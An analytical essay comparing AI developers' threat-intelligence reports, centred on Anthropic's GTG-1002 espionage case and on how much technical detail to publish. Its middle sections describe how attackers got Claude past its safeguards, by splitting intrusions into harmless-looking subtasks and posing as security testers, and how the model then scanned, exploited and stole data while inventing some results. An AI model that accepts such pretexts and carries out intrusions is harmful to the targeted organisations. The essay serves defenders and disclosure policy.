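Attackers read these reports. Leaked messages from Conti, a ransomware gang, include discussions of security companies' posts. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and other Trend Micro researchers, cites these leaks and tests whether AI makes such reading more dangerous. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 their company's published analysis of tools used by Earth Alux, an espionage group, and had it write similar malware.

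The model produced code that imitated parts of the group's backdoor, including how it communicated and stayed on a computer. The code matched the original about as closely as the blog post's description did. It didn't work as written, and the researchers concluded that someone with technical skill would still have to finish it. They also found it easy to avoid safeguards by using uncensored models that anyone can download.

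This shows that a detailed report can save an attacker some work, but not how much. The researchers didn't describe a comparison with a model that had no report or a vaguer one, so it is hard to know how much of the code the model could have written without the blog post.

The evidence that criminals already do this is weaker than some coverage suggests. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* describes a test by Trend Micro's own researchers, not by hackers. Robert McArdle, who leads Trend Micro's threat research, told ITPro that criminals discuss AI coding on their forums and that some existing malware looks AI-written. Neither fact shows that anyone started from a published report. There is closer evidence from 2026. Anthropic found that a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect reports of software flaws that researchers had submitted for rewards,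 and used them to study particular targets. exploit_agent, the system Google described in November, turned published security fixes into attacks. Attackers who can do that can probably do the same with threat reports.

McArdle advises publishers to keep publishing but to leave out the code-level account of how the malware works. He told Assured (2025) that publication probably still helps defenders more than attackers. Flores and colleagues agree, and recommend that publishers test how someone could misuse a description before releasing it. Their argument gives a company little reason to withhold indicators, because a domain name doesn't help a model write malware.

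The researchers also warn that copied malware can mislead investigators about who is behind an attack, as shared tools already do.

### The GTG-1002 case

The fiercest dispute over withheld detail concerns the espionage campaign that Anthropic named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. Anthropic's automated systems flagged it in mid-September 2025, and investigators spent the next ten days working out its extent. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about seven weeks after those ten days ended, and didn't explain the gap.

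The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by themselves, then gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or choosing which data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign.

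The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

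Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, victims' names or quoted prompts. It described the attackers' tools only by type, such as "network scanners" and "password crackers". A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of the case, which had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had actually made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person, but the original figure was at least hundreds of times too high.

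### "Nothing to search for"

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing a defender could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A specialist who writes as djnn said such reports normally include domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and ATT&CK techniques. The Stack, which quoted djnn, noted that Volexity and OpenAI had published more technical detail about other cases a month earlier.

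Anthropic replied that it had shared indicators privately. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that technology firms, research labs and others with sharing agreements had received them, but that this was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". That answers the charge that Anthropic kept the indicators to itself, but Klein gave no reason for excluding everyone else. A chemical manufacturer without an agreement could have been one of the 30 targets and still had no indicators to search for, unless Anthropic or a partner had contacted it.

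MITRE has since used Anthropic's report to map the campaign to more than two dozen ATT&CK techniques. One is creating a local account as a backdoor, which a company can look for. The report did contain usable information, then, but many other attackers create such accounts, so finding one wouldn't show that GTG-1002 was responsible.

The security blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic gave defenders no hard data but gave capable hackers a blueprint. The complaint about the blueprint seems weaker, because Anthropic's general description probably taught a capable hacker little. Researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework for ransomware, CyberScoop noted, and ready-made tools for connecting AI models to hacking software were easy to find.

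### "No way to check"

Djnn also objected that outsiders couldn't verify much of the report. Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out indicators so that nobody could challenge its account, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer.

Victims could privately check parts of the story against their own records, and other AI companies could search for the indicators. Anthropic also gave more detail a month later, when Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, testified before Congress. As evidence for blaming China, he cited the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and a work schedule with lunch breaks and Chinese holidays off (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*,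 2026). Klein told CyberScoop that there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends the report more broadly, arguing that only model providers can see this kind of misuse, so nobody would know about it without their reports. That is slightly overstated, since Cisco Talos later recovered prompt logs from attackers' own machines. Forrester's argument is a good reason to welcome the report, but it also makes the critics' point more important, because a claim that only one company can check needs more supporting evidence than usual.

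Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, took a position between the two sides. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know where the model had failed, how often people had stepped in, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Anthropic could have answered many of these questions without naming a victim. An outside reviewer could also have read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement and reported whether they supported the main claims.

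### "Familiar tools"

Beaumont argued that the attackers used standard tools that defenders could already detect. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) added that the low success rate made the automation less impressive. It reported that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has made attacks easier for decades without transforming them. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else.

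Anthropic agreed about the tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Forrester similarly says that attackers rarely need anything new to succeed. Graham's claim was about labour. Anthropic's preliminary estimate was that one operator using Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

The success rate matters less if attempts take little work. Suppose a team of ten people spends a month attacking ten organisations and breaks into three, while one person with an AI attacks 30 in the same month and breaks into four. The person with the AI has a lower success rate, 13% against 30%, but breaks into one more organisation with a tenth of the staff. Anthropic published neither the exact number of break-ins nor the number of people who built the framework, so it is unclear whether GTG-1002 achieved anything like this.

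Tentler's doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2025, since Anthropic has found criminals, a hacktivist and Russian spies all working this way.

Another puzzle was why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham gave the simpler explanation that American models were the best available. His explanation seems more likely, since the group went to a lot of trouble to hide.

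### "Marketing"

Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so LeCun also had an interest in the argument.

Forrester concedes that these reports are partly marketing. Businesses hesitate to buy AI that they don't trust, and reading that the developer caught an attacker reassures them. Anthropic also used the case politically when Graham cited it at the hearing to support restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

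But a self-serving report can still be accurate, and Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had at first failed to stop the attackers and that its product had made up results. Forrester also argues that it is unfair to expect AI companies to write to the standard of the best security companies. This is a fair excuse for clumsy presentation but a less convincing one for missing evidence, since defenders need the same information whoever publishes it.

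### Where the 80 to 90 percent came from

Anthropic based the figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It didn't publish the calculation, and it described what it had measured as "tactical work" in the full report, "the campaign" in the summary and the campaign's "tasks" in Graham's written testimony. Measuring each of these could produce a different percentage.

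The evidence shows extensive automation, because requests arrived at several per second, faster than a person could type them. Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files. But a fast script can send requests that a person planned in advance, so speed alone doesn't show that the AI made the decisions. The framework, which was ordinary software, also kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

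Two examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check. One covers finding and exploiting a weakness, and the other covers stealing a database. Each lists what Claude did, what the operator did and how long both took.

| Way of counting | Exploiting a weakness | Stealing a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the listed steps | 14 of 16, or 88% | 9 of 11, or 82% |
| Claude's share of the time | 86% to 99% | 86% to 99% |

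Both shares of the steps fall between 80 and 90 percent. This may be a coincidence, because the number of steps depends on how finely the author divided the work. "Scans target infrastructure" and "maps attack surface" count as two steps here, but another analyst might count them as one.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". If building it took 300 hours of human work, and each of 30 targets then took ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of an operator's, Claude would have done 300 of the 315 hours of work on the attack itself, or 95%. With the framework included, its share would be 300 of 615 hours, or 49%. Both percentages would be correct, but the 49% would give a better idea of the human work needed to start such a campaign, and the 95% of the human work needed to attack one more target.

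Anthropic could have supported its estimate by publishing:

- what it counted as a task, and whether failed tasks and invented results were included
- the number of tasks that Claude, the operators and ordinary software each performed
- the range across the 30 targets, since an average could hide large differences
- a separate estimate of the work that went into the framework
- how often two analysts agreed when they classified the same sample of tasks

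None of this would have identified a victim or given an attacker a usable prompt.

### A procedure for each detail

A company could put every item in its file through the same steps:

1. **Find a use for it.** Name a reader and what that reader would do with the detail. If nobody would act on it and no claim depends on it, leave it out.
2. **Protect other people.** If it identifies a victim, a customer or a bystander, remove the identifying part or ask for permission.
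3. **Test what it gives attackers.** Check whether the detail is already public. Then give the draft to an AI model and see what it can build from it, as Flores and colleagues recommend. If the detail adds little, publish it now.
4. **Delay it if the danger will pass.** Choose an event, such as a software fix or the seizure of a server, and a latest date for publication in case the event never happens.
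5. **Restrict it if the danger will last.** Give it to the people who can use it safely, and tell everyone else how to request it.
6. **Explain what is missing.** State what kind of detail the report leaves out and why, unless the explanation would itself do harm.

The company should then reread its main claims. If it has withheld the evidence for one of them, it can ask an outside reviewer to examine that evidence, or it can make a weaker claim.

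For the attack on the water company, the results might look like this:

| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | publish now | other utilities can check for it, and the method is well known |
| Address of the control server | delay for up to two weeks | the cloud provider needs time to copy the disk |
| The malware | restrict the file, publish its fingerprint | security companies need the file, but other people only need to search for it |
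| The administrator's password | withhold | only the water company needs to know which password to change |
| Names of the 12 other utilities | withhold | the developer can warn them privately, and some were never attacked |
| The claim that a rival's model wrote the malware | restrict to the rival until it has checked | the attacker may be wrong or lying |

Under this procedure, Anthropic would probably have included the breakdown of the 80 to 90 percent figure in its original report on GTG-1002. It could have published the server addresses after its partners had searched for them, unless it had a lasting reason to keep them private. In that case, it could have told readers the kind of reason.

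## The published reports compared item by item

Anthropic's next report after GTG-1002, published in September 2026, gave readers attackers' internet addresses, Telegram groups and domains to search for. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had declined to publish any indicators. The new report still has gaps, as do Google's and OpenAI's, but each company leaves out different information. For example, Google gives technique identifiers that Anthropic omits, and OpenAI shows more of its evidence for who was responsible.

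A 12-item checklist makes these gaps easier to see. For each item, a report scores 0 if the information is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it is usable, meaning a reader could act on it or compare it with another company's report.

| Item | What earns a 1 | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | the reader has to infer the start or the end | both dates |
| Selection rule | a hint about why the company chose these cases | the kind of case it favoured |
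| Totals | the number of operations found or the number published | both numbers |
| Model and access route | one of the two, or both for only some cases | both, for most cases |
| Actor name | only the company's own label | names that other companies or the attackers use, where known |
| Confidence | hedged wording | hedged wording and the evidence behind it, for most cases |
| Basis for the AI's role | a description of what the AI did | also evidence that a reader can examine, such as a prompt or code |
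| Outcome for victims | results for some cases, or a statement that they are unknown | results for most cases, with attempts kept apart from break-ins |
| Indicators | names of malware, or a pointer to another company's list | a public list |
| ATT&CK mapping | stages of the attack, or the company's own labels | ATT&CK identifiers |
| Who was notified | kinds of recipient | kinds of recipient for each case, with dates |
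| Delay | a reader can work out a rough range | dates of detection and publication for each case |

The scores below are our own judgments, and another careful reader could score several of the reports a point higher or lower. They measure how specific a report is, not whether it is correct.

### Three reports scored

The table covers the hacking cases in Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026, Google's AI Threat Tracker of 11 May 2026 and the three hacking cases that OpenAI published in October 2025. Google has published two newer issues, so its column describes the series as it stood in May. A dash marks an unscored item, which counts neither for nor against the company.

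| Item | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Nimmo and colleagues (OpenAI), October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2 | 1 | – |
| Selection rule | 2 | 0 | – |
| Totals | 0 | 0 | – |
| Model and access route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actor name | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Basis for the AI's role | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome for victims | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Indicators | 2 | 1 | 1 |
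| ATT&CK mapping | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Who was notified | 1 | 1 | – |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | – |

Anthropic's total score is 16 out of 24 and Google's is 13, but these totals are a poor basis for a ranking because they weight every item equally. A security team that wants something to search for cares mostly about indicators, while a diplomat cares about the evidence for attribution.

Neither Anthropic nor Google states how many hacking operations it found in the period, so readers can't tell what share of them it published. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts doesn't supply Anthropic's total, because it stops in March 2026 and includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

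### The close calls

**Period.** Anthropic gets a 2 because it gives the first and last months, December 2025 and August 2026. That is nine months, but it describes the work as covering "the past eight months" in its introduction and "the past six months" at the start of the hacking cases, so the dates are a better basis for calculating a monthly rate. Google's May issue covers developments since its February report but gives no end date.

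**Selection rule.** Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can tell how its sample is skewed. Google names its sources of information but doesn't explain how it chose the cases it reports from them.

**Model and access route.** Anthropic names the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families for the hacking cases as a whole, so readers can't tell which group used which model. Google identifies the exact Gemini model that one piece of Android malware used and how the malware connected to it. For its most important case, the attack on a previously unknown software flaw, Google reports only that the model probably wasn't Gemini.

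**Actor name.** All three companies score a 2, though Anthropic only barely. It links two of its six groups to more widely used names, Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters, and gives online handles for some of the others. It also refers to GTG-1002 as "GTG-10002", which may be a typing error or a new numbering scheme, so a search for one label will miss the other.

**Confidence.** OpenAI has the only score of 2. It explained that it linked one set of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw the owners post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. The accounts had sought help with a remote-access program, password stealers and ways to avoid detection. OpenAI also gave its reasons in the Chinese-language case and declined to attribute the Korean-language one.

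Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard but does not identify that reporting or show what matched. Google gives detailed reasons for its high confidence that criminals used AI, but applies labels such as "PRC-nexus" (linked to China) to other groups without explaining why.

**Basis for the AI's role.** Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes examples of its evidence, so a sceptical programmer can examine them and disagree. One is a prompt telling Gemini that it was a security expert on routers. Another is the code that exploited the previously unknown flaw, which contained tutorial-style explanations and a severity rating that the AI had apparently invented. In CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, code comments describe whole blocks as unused. Google's analysts think the attackers asked for this filler to hide the harmful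 part.

Anthropic describes its model's actions in more depth but shows less of the underlying evidence. In one theft, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic states that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" but gives no calculation for this, and it gave none for its figure of 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002.

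Google's kind of evidence may become harder to find, because attackers are learning to remove the signs of AI use. Axios reported that one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its text, and an attacker could just as easily ask for code without tutorial comments. The AI developer could still tell from the prompts that its model had written the code.

**Outcome for victims.** Anthropic usually distinguishes the organisations attackers targeted from those they broke into. It reports that GTG-20006 took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes what GTG-10007 reached or took at three of them. Anthropic's reporting is weakest on GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, because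 it doesn't state how many of those attacks worked.

Google gets a 1 because its May issue covers outcomes unevenly. Google's analysts believe they may have stopped the criminals from using the unknown flaw in a mass attack. They also describe a suspected Chinese group that used AI attack tools against a Japanese technology firm, but they don't say whether the group got in. OpenAI gets a 1 partly because it acknowledges that it couldn't confirm whether the phishing operators had automated their campaign.

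**Indicators.** Anthropic provides indicator lists for five of its six groups. It provides none for GTG-10007, the group that included the students in Hunan, and doesn't explain why. Google's May issue names malware and tools but doesn't list addresses or file fingerprints. The news site iAfrica reported that Google made the February issue's indicators available to registered users, which is less convenient than a public page but much more open than a private agreement. OpenAI scores 1 because it points readers to reports by Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity.

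**ATT&CK mapping.** Google lists 13 techniques with their identifiers and an example of each. Nine of them concern scouting a target or preparing tools, which fits the 832-account study's finding that attackers mostly used AI for preparation. Google also lists 12 entries from ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems. ATLAS has an entry for deploying an AI agent, so it covers some of the behaviour that Guru and colleagues couldn't find in ATT&CK.

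Anthropic sorts attackers' actions by stage, such as reconnaissance and initial access, but leaves out the ATT&CK identifiers, even though its researchers had matched 13,873 observations to that framework three months earlier.

**Who was notified.** In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. For GTG-10007, it mentions only bans and extra monitoring, though it says generally that it shared intelligence "where appropriate". Google reported the software flaw to the software's maker. Neither company gives the date of any warning.

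### How Anthropic's series has changed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opened with GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic described the attack phase by phase and ended most of these descriptions with a short statement of the AI's role.

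Anthropic's report also printed "simulated" versions of the attacker's instructions, the AI's summaries and a ransom note. These give a good idea of how the attacker worked without giving anyone text to reuse. But readers can't tell which details came from the real conversations, so the examples are illustrations more than evidence. Anthropic shared the technical indicators only with "key partners".

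In September 2026, Anthropic replaced the reconstructed conversations in its hacking cases with diagrams of the attackers' workflows. The diagrams are the best part of the series. For GTG-10007, they show how AI agents took apart the software of security products, guessed where the flaws were, wrote attack code and tested it on laboratory copies. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In another, 13 AI agents collected material from websites on a schedule without supervision.

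The workflows also show that the group's members mostly developed the system and read its output, and took part directly once there was a way into a network. An AI developer is well placed to describe this division of work because it sees the instructions and the results in order.

GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several companies' models, then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed and that its own systems were never compromised. That may well be true, but Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and it would be useful for an outside reviewer to check the claim.

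### How Google's series has changed

Google's trackers are the most regular series, and each issue tends to highlight a new development. In November 2025, Google described the first malware it had seen that called an AI model while running. In February 2026, it found attackers "beginning to show interest" in AI agents. In May, it reported the first case in which it believed AI had helped develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The main example in the September issue was the credential theft that took less than six hours, and in the November issue it was exploit_agent.

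This is a useful record of when each kind of attack first appeared, but much less useful for judging how common each became, because Google doesn't report how many similar cases it saw afterwards.

Google does return to the same malware in later issues. PROMPTFLUX appears in the November 2025 and May 2026 issues, and HONESTCUE in the February and May 2026 issues. Google also adds to other companies' findings. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. Early reports described how it used Gemini to keep itself open on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the component that queries Gemini could also serve other purposes. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, receives instructions about where to tap or swipe, and carries them out.

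Few companies could have investigated PROMPTSPY as fully as Google did. Google employs malware analysts, runs the model that the malware queried, and operates the main Android app store, where it found no apps containing the malware.

The trackers leave out some material that Google publishes elsewhere. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant and published on 30 October, gives defenders guidance on attackers' AI frameworks. A score based on the trackers alone therefore understates what Google publishes. The trackers do cover Google's own response. In the September issue, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief, Google reported disabling accounts and other assets behind several campaigns and using what it had learned to improve its models' safeguards.

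### Has OpenAI stopped publishing hacking cases?

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no OpenAI report from after October 2025 on an outside intruder. The three hacking cases from that month are in the original collection, and each also has its own page on OpenAI's website.

OpenAI's February 2026 collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers scams, influence operations and one case OpenAI classes as "virtual targeting". Despite its title, "Cyber Special Operations" is about a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and to harass dissidents. Of the shorter pieces OpenAI has published since June, the one on extracting a model's hidden reasoning comes closest to a hacking case. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model, and OpenAI states that they did not break its encryption or get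 into a database.

OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link. In October 2025, OpenAI had cited an email address and Telegram posts to support weaker claims about attackers. OpenAI may have good reasons to protect its evidence, but it has given readers less evidence for an accusation against a competitor.

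The lack of newer hacking cases in OpenAI's public reports is poor evidence that hackers have stopped using ChatGPT, because OpenAI may have reported cases only in private or decided that propaganda cases were more important to publicise.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far propaganda spreads, so readers can compare the reach of campaigns that the two companies found separately. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI put one campaign in Category One because it stayed on a single platform and hardly anyone responded. Hacking reports have no shared scale for comparing break-ins.

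OpenAI's hacking cases also differ from Anthropic's in how attackers used AI. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI repeatedly found attackers adding AI to their existing methods, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic found attackers who had built their operations around it. The later cases may reflect a real change, but they come from a different company's users and from a selection that favoured novel cases.

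### How long the companies waited

The ideal measure of delay is the time from detection to publication. Companies seldom give the detection date, so most rows in this table use another starting date.

| Case | Earliest date available | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, GTG-1002 | flagged in mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | about two months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 cases | disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | ten days to just over nine months |
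| Anthropic, the hacktivist GTG-50029 | active in spring 2026 | 10 September 2026 | roughly three to six months |
| Google, TeamPCP | criminals claimed the attacks in late March 2026 | 11 May 2026 | six to seven weeks |
| Google, a cloud break-in using AI agents | second quarter of 2026 | 8 September 2026 | ten weeks to just over five months |
| OpenAI, extraction of hidden reasoning | first activity in early July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 12 to 13 weeks |

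Only the GTG-1002 row starts from detection. Anthropic's most heavily criticised report is therefore the one with the clearest timeline.

The other gaps can mislead. Suppose two companies each publish a report on 1 September about an attack that began on 1 June. The first company noticed the attack on 2 June and spent three months investigating and writing. The second noticed it on 30 August and published two days later. The gap is three months for both, but the first company needs to publish faster and the second needs to detect attacks sooner.

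Publishing cases one at a time could shorten the delay, because a finished case doesn't have to wait for others. It is hard to tell whether this has worked for OpenAI. Its collections used to come out about every four months, so a case finished at a random time would have waited two months on average. The hidden-reasoning post appeared about three months after the first activity, but OpenAI may have needed most of that time to notice and investigate the campaign.

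A long delay before publication reduces the usefulness of Anthropic's lists of internet addresses more than that of its account of how GTG-10007 organised its agents. If an attacker used an address in December and a company finds it in its September records, the company could end up investigating an innocent visitor who had the address in September.

### Companies outside the table

The comparison did not cover publications by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so their absence from the table does not mean that they publish nothing.

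Microsoft published a July 2026 report on hotel Wi-Fi attacks and named the method CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later added that GTG-20006 had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. GTG-20006 used guest information from the hotels' systems to choose further targets, especially people connected with Ukraine.

Developers of open-weight models would probably score low on some items if added to the table, because they see little of how people use their models. They could still report on any hosted service they run.

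### What a company's business explains

Companies that respond to break-ins should be able to publish more evidence from victims, while AI developers that don't do this work should know more about prompts and workflows. The reports partly fit this pattern. Google's Mandiant worked with many victims of TeamPCP, a criminal group that planted malicious code in software that other companies use. Google Threat Intelligence Group could therefore describe how the group got in, which cloud keys and GitHub tokens it stole, and how it made money from them by partnering with extortion gangs. In the cases it reported in October 2025, OpenAI had the attackers' requests but depended on other companies to learn what had happened to victims.

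Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern, because it scores higher than Google for outcomes even though it has no business that investigates break-ins for victims. This is probably because of how attackers used its model. If an attacker has an AI agent log in to a victim's system and copy a database, the agent needs the results to choose its next step, so those results appear in the developer's records. A developer can therefore learn more about victims as attackers hand over more of the work to the agent.

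The developer's view is limited to the data the agent handles, which usually doesn't show whether the victim paid a ransom or removed the intruder. Google might score higher on a newer issue of its tracker, since the September issue drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins that used AI agents, as CyberInsider noted.

Several other differences have little to do with a company's line of business:

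- **Totals and dates.** Any developer can count the operations it has stopped and record when it noticed each one.
- **ATT&CK identifiers.** Anthropic had the skills and the data to include them in September 2026, but it didn't.
- **Public indicators.** Anthropic began to publish them without acquiring a security business. It may have been responding to the criticism of the GTG-1002 report, but it hasn't given a reason.
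- **Choice of subject.** OpenAI and Anthropic both see their users' prompts, and both investigate hacking and propaganda. Since the end of October 2025, Anthropic has published cases on seven hacking groups, while the searches found none from OpenAI.

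## What defenders can do with more or less detail

A published report protects people only if a security team changes something after reading it. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The team checks that the information is genuine and relevant to its own systems, works out whether its existing defences would catch the attack, and then looks for signs that the attacker is already inside. The team can get stuck at any of these steps if the report is vague.

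A hypothetical company in Poland makes drone parts. It has 400 employees, two of whom work on security. Everyone uses Microsoft 365 for email, and the sales staff often stay in hotels.

### Four jobs for a security team

The two security people can do four things with a report:

| Job | Detail they need | What they must guess without it |
|---|---|---|
| Search past logs | domains, addresses and file fingerprints, with the dates of use | what to look for, and how far back |
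| Write detections | what the attacker does on a victim's computer, in order | which behaviour separates the attacker from a colleague |
| Change settings | the feature or flaw that the attacker relied on | which setting would have stopped the attack |
| Set priorities | the attacker's targets, aims, speed and results | whether the company is a likely target, and what other work can wait |

Searching is the quickest job, since a list of a dozen domains takes minutes to check. But Vasan and colleagues point out that if the publisher picked the wrong indicators, every team that uses them gets false alarms. Some larger companies employ full-time threat hunters to look for intruders that existing defences have missed (*Fuzzy to Clear*, 2024). The drone company has nobody to spare for this, so it depends more on a good list.

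Writing a detection rule takes longer, because the rule has to catch the attacker without raising an alarm whenever somebody installs a program. Publishers rarely supply these rules. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about six million records in a standard sharing format and found that only 0.09% of the indicators came with a detection rule.

A company can protect itself by changing its settings even if it never finds the attacker, but its security team has to know which feature the attacker abused. If a report's only detail is that "the attackers compromised cloud accounts", the team can't tell whether to change password rules, sign-in methods or app permissions.

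To set priorities, defenders need to know who the attacker is after. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) traces the public warnings that came before major attacks. Security companies had reported that the DarkSide ransomware group had emerged 270 days before it hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021. A report on the group's recruitment and methods came out 16 days before the attack, and the US government's advisory followed four days after it. Sixteen days is enough time to test backups, but the warning stands out partly because of hindsight. In April 2021, a pipeline operator would have had to pick DarkSide out of the other groups that security companies were writing about.

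### CaptiveCrunch and GTG-20006

Three companies described parts of one Russian espionage operation within seven weeks. The security company ReliaQuest published first, on 23 July 2026, with *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues reported that attackers had taken over guest Wi-Fi equipment at hotels and conference centres and used it to send guests to fake Microsoft pages. They thought the methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, but did not attribute the campaign.

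Eight days later, Microsoft attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. This difference hardly matters for the main defence that Capraro and colleagues recommended, an always-on VPN that sends all of a laptop's traffic through the company's own network. The VPN stops whichever Russian service controls the hotel's equipment from redirecting that traffic.

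In its CaptiveCrunch report, Microsoft explained how guests were attacked. Some downloaded a fake browser or system update, which installed malware that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and switch on the microphone. From 16 July, others landed on pages that asked them to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. Entering the code let the attacker into their account. Microsoft advised companies to block this sign-in method wherever they can. It also published 12 indicators, a list of relevant alerts and ready-made log searches. One search looks for programs that appear on a computer within two minutes after it joins a network like a hotel's, though Microsoft warns that some matches will be harmless.

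Microsoft stated that the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of these operations, and it suspected that AI had helped write one of the malware programs. The program's comments explained each choice in the code and named the Microsoft detections the author wanted to avoid. But Microsoft didn't describe how the attackers organised their use of AI.

Anthropic reported in September that GTG-20006 used AI agents to research and register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens automatically. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

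Anthropic also listed more than 20 targeted organisations by type. The group targeted Ukrainian officials and also sought drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and it stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

For the Polish company, the two reports are worth more together:

| Job | Microsoft's report alone | Anthropic's report alone | Both |
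|---|---|---|---|
| Search past logs | 12 dated indicators and ready-made searches | Anthropic's own indicators | a wider search, going back to February |
| Write detections | the malware's behaviour, step by step | a warning that the group rebuilds malware once a product detects it | rules for behaviour, with little time spent on particular files |
| Change settings | block the sign-in method, avoid hotel Wi-Fi | the same sign-in trick, with a link to Microsoft's advice | little beyond Microsoft's advice |
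| Set priorities | a threat to travellers, from a group known for targeting governments, diplomats, NGOs and IT providers | a threat to drone manufacturers | protect the sales staff's laptops first |

The last row probably matters most. A reader of Microsoft's report could reasonably have concluded that Russian spies had little interest in a small manufacturer. A reader of Anthropic's report would have known that the spies were interested in drones and that hotel Wi-Fi was one route of attack, but would have had to find the protective settings elsewhere.

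Joining the two accounts still takes some guesswork. Microsoft calls the main malware programs CornFlake and ChocoShell, while Anthropic lists five names for the group's Windows malware and doesn't match them to Microsoft's. CornFlake poses as a cloud synchronisation service and one of Anthropic's names is CloudSyncSvc, so these may well be the same program. If the team guesses wrong, it could remove one program and leave another running. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the companies were in a good position to match the names themselves.

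### Why some details last longer than others

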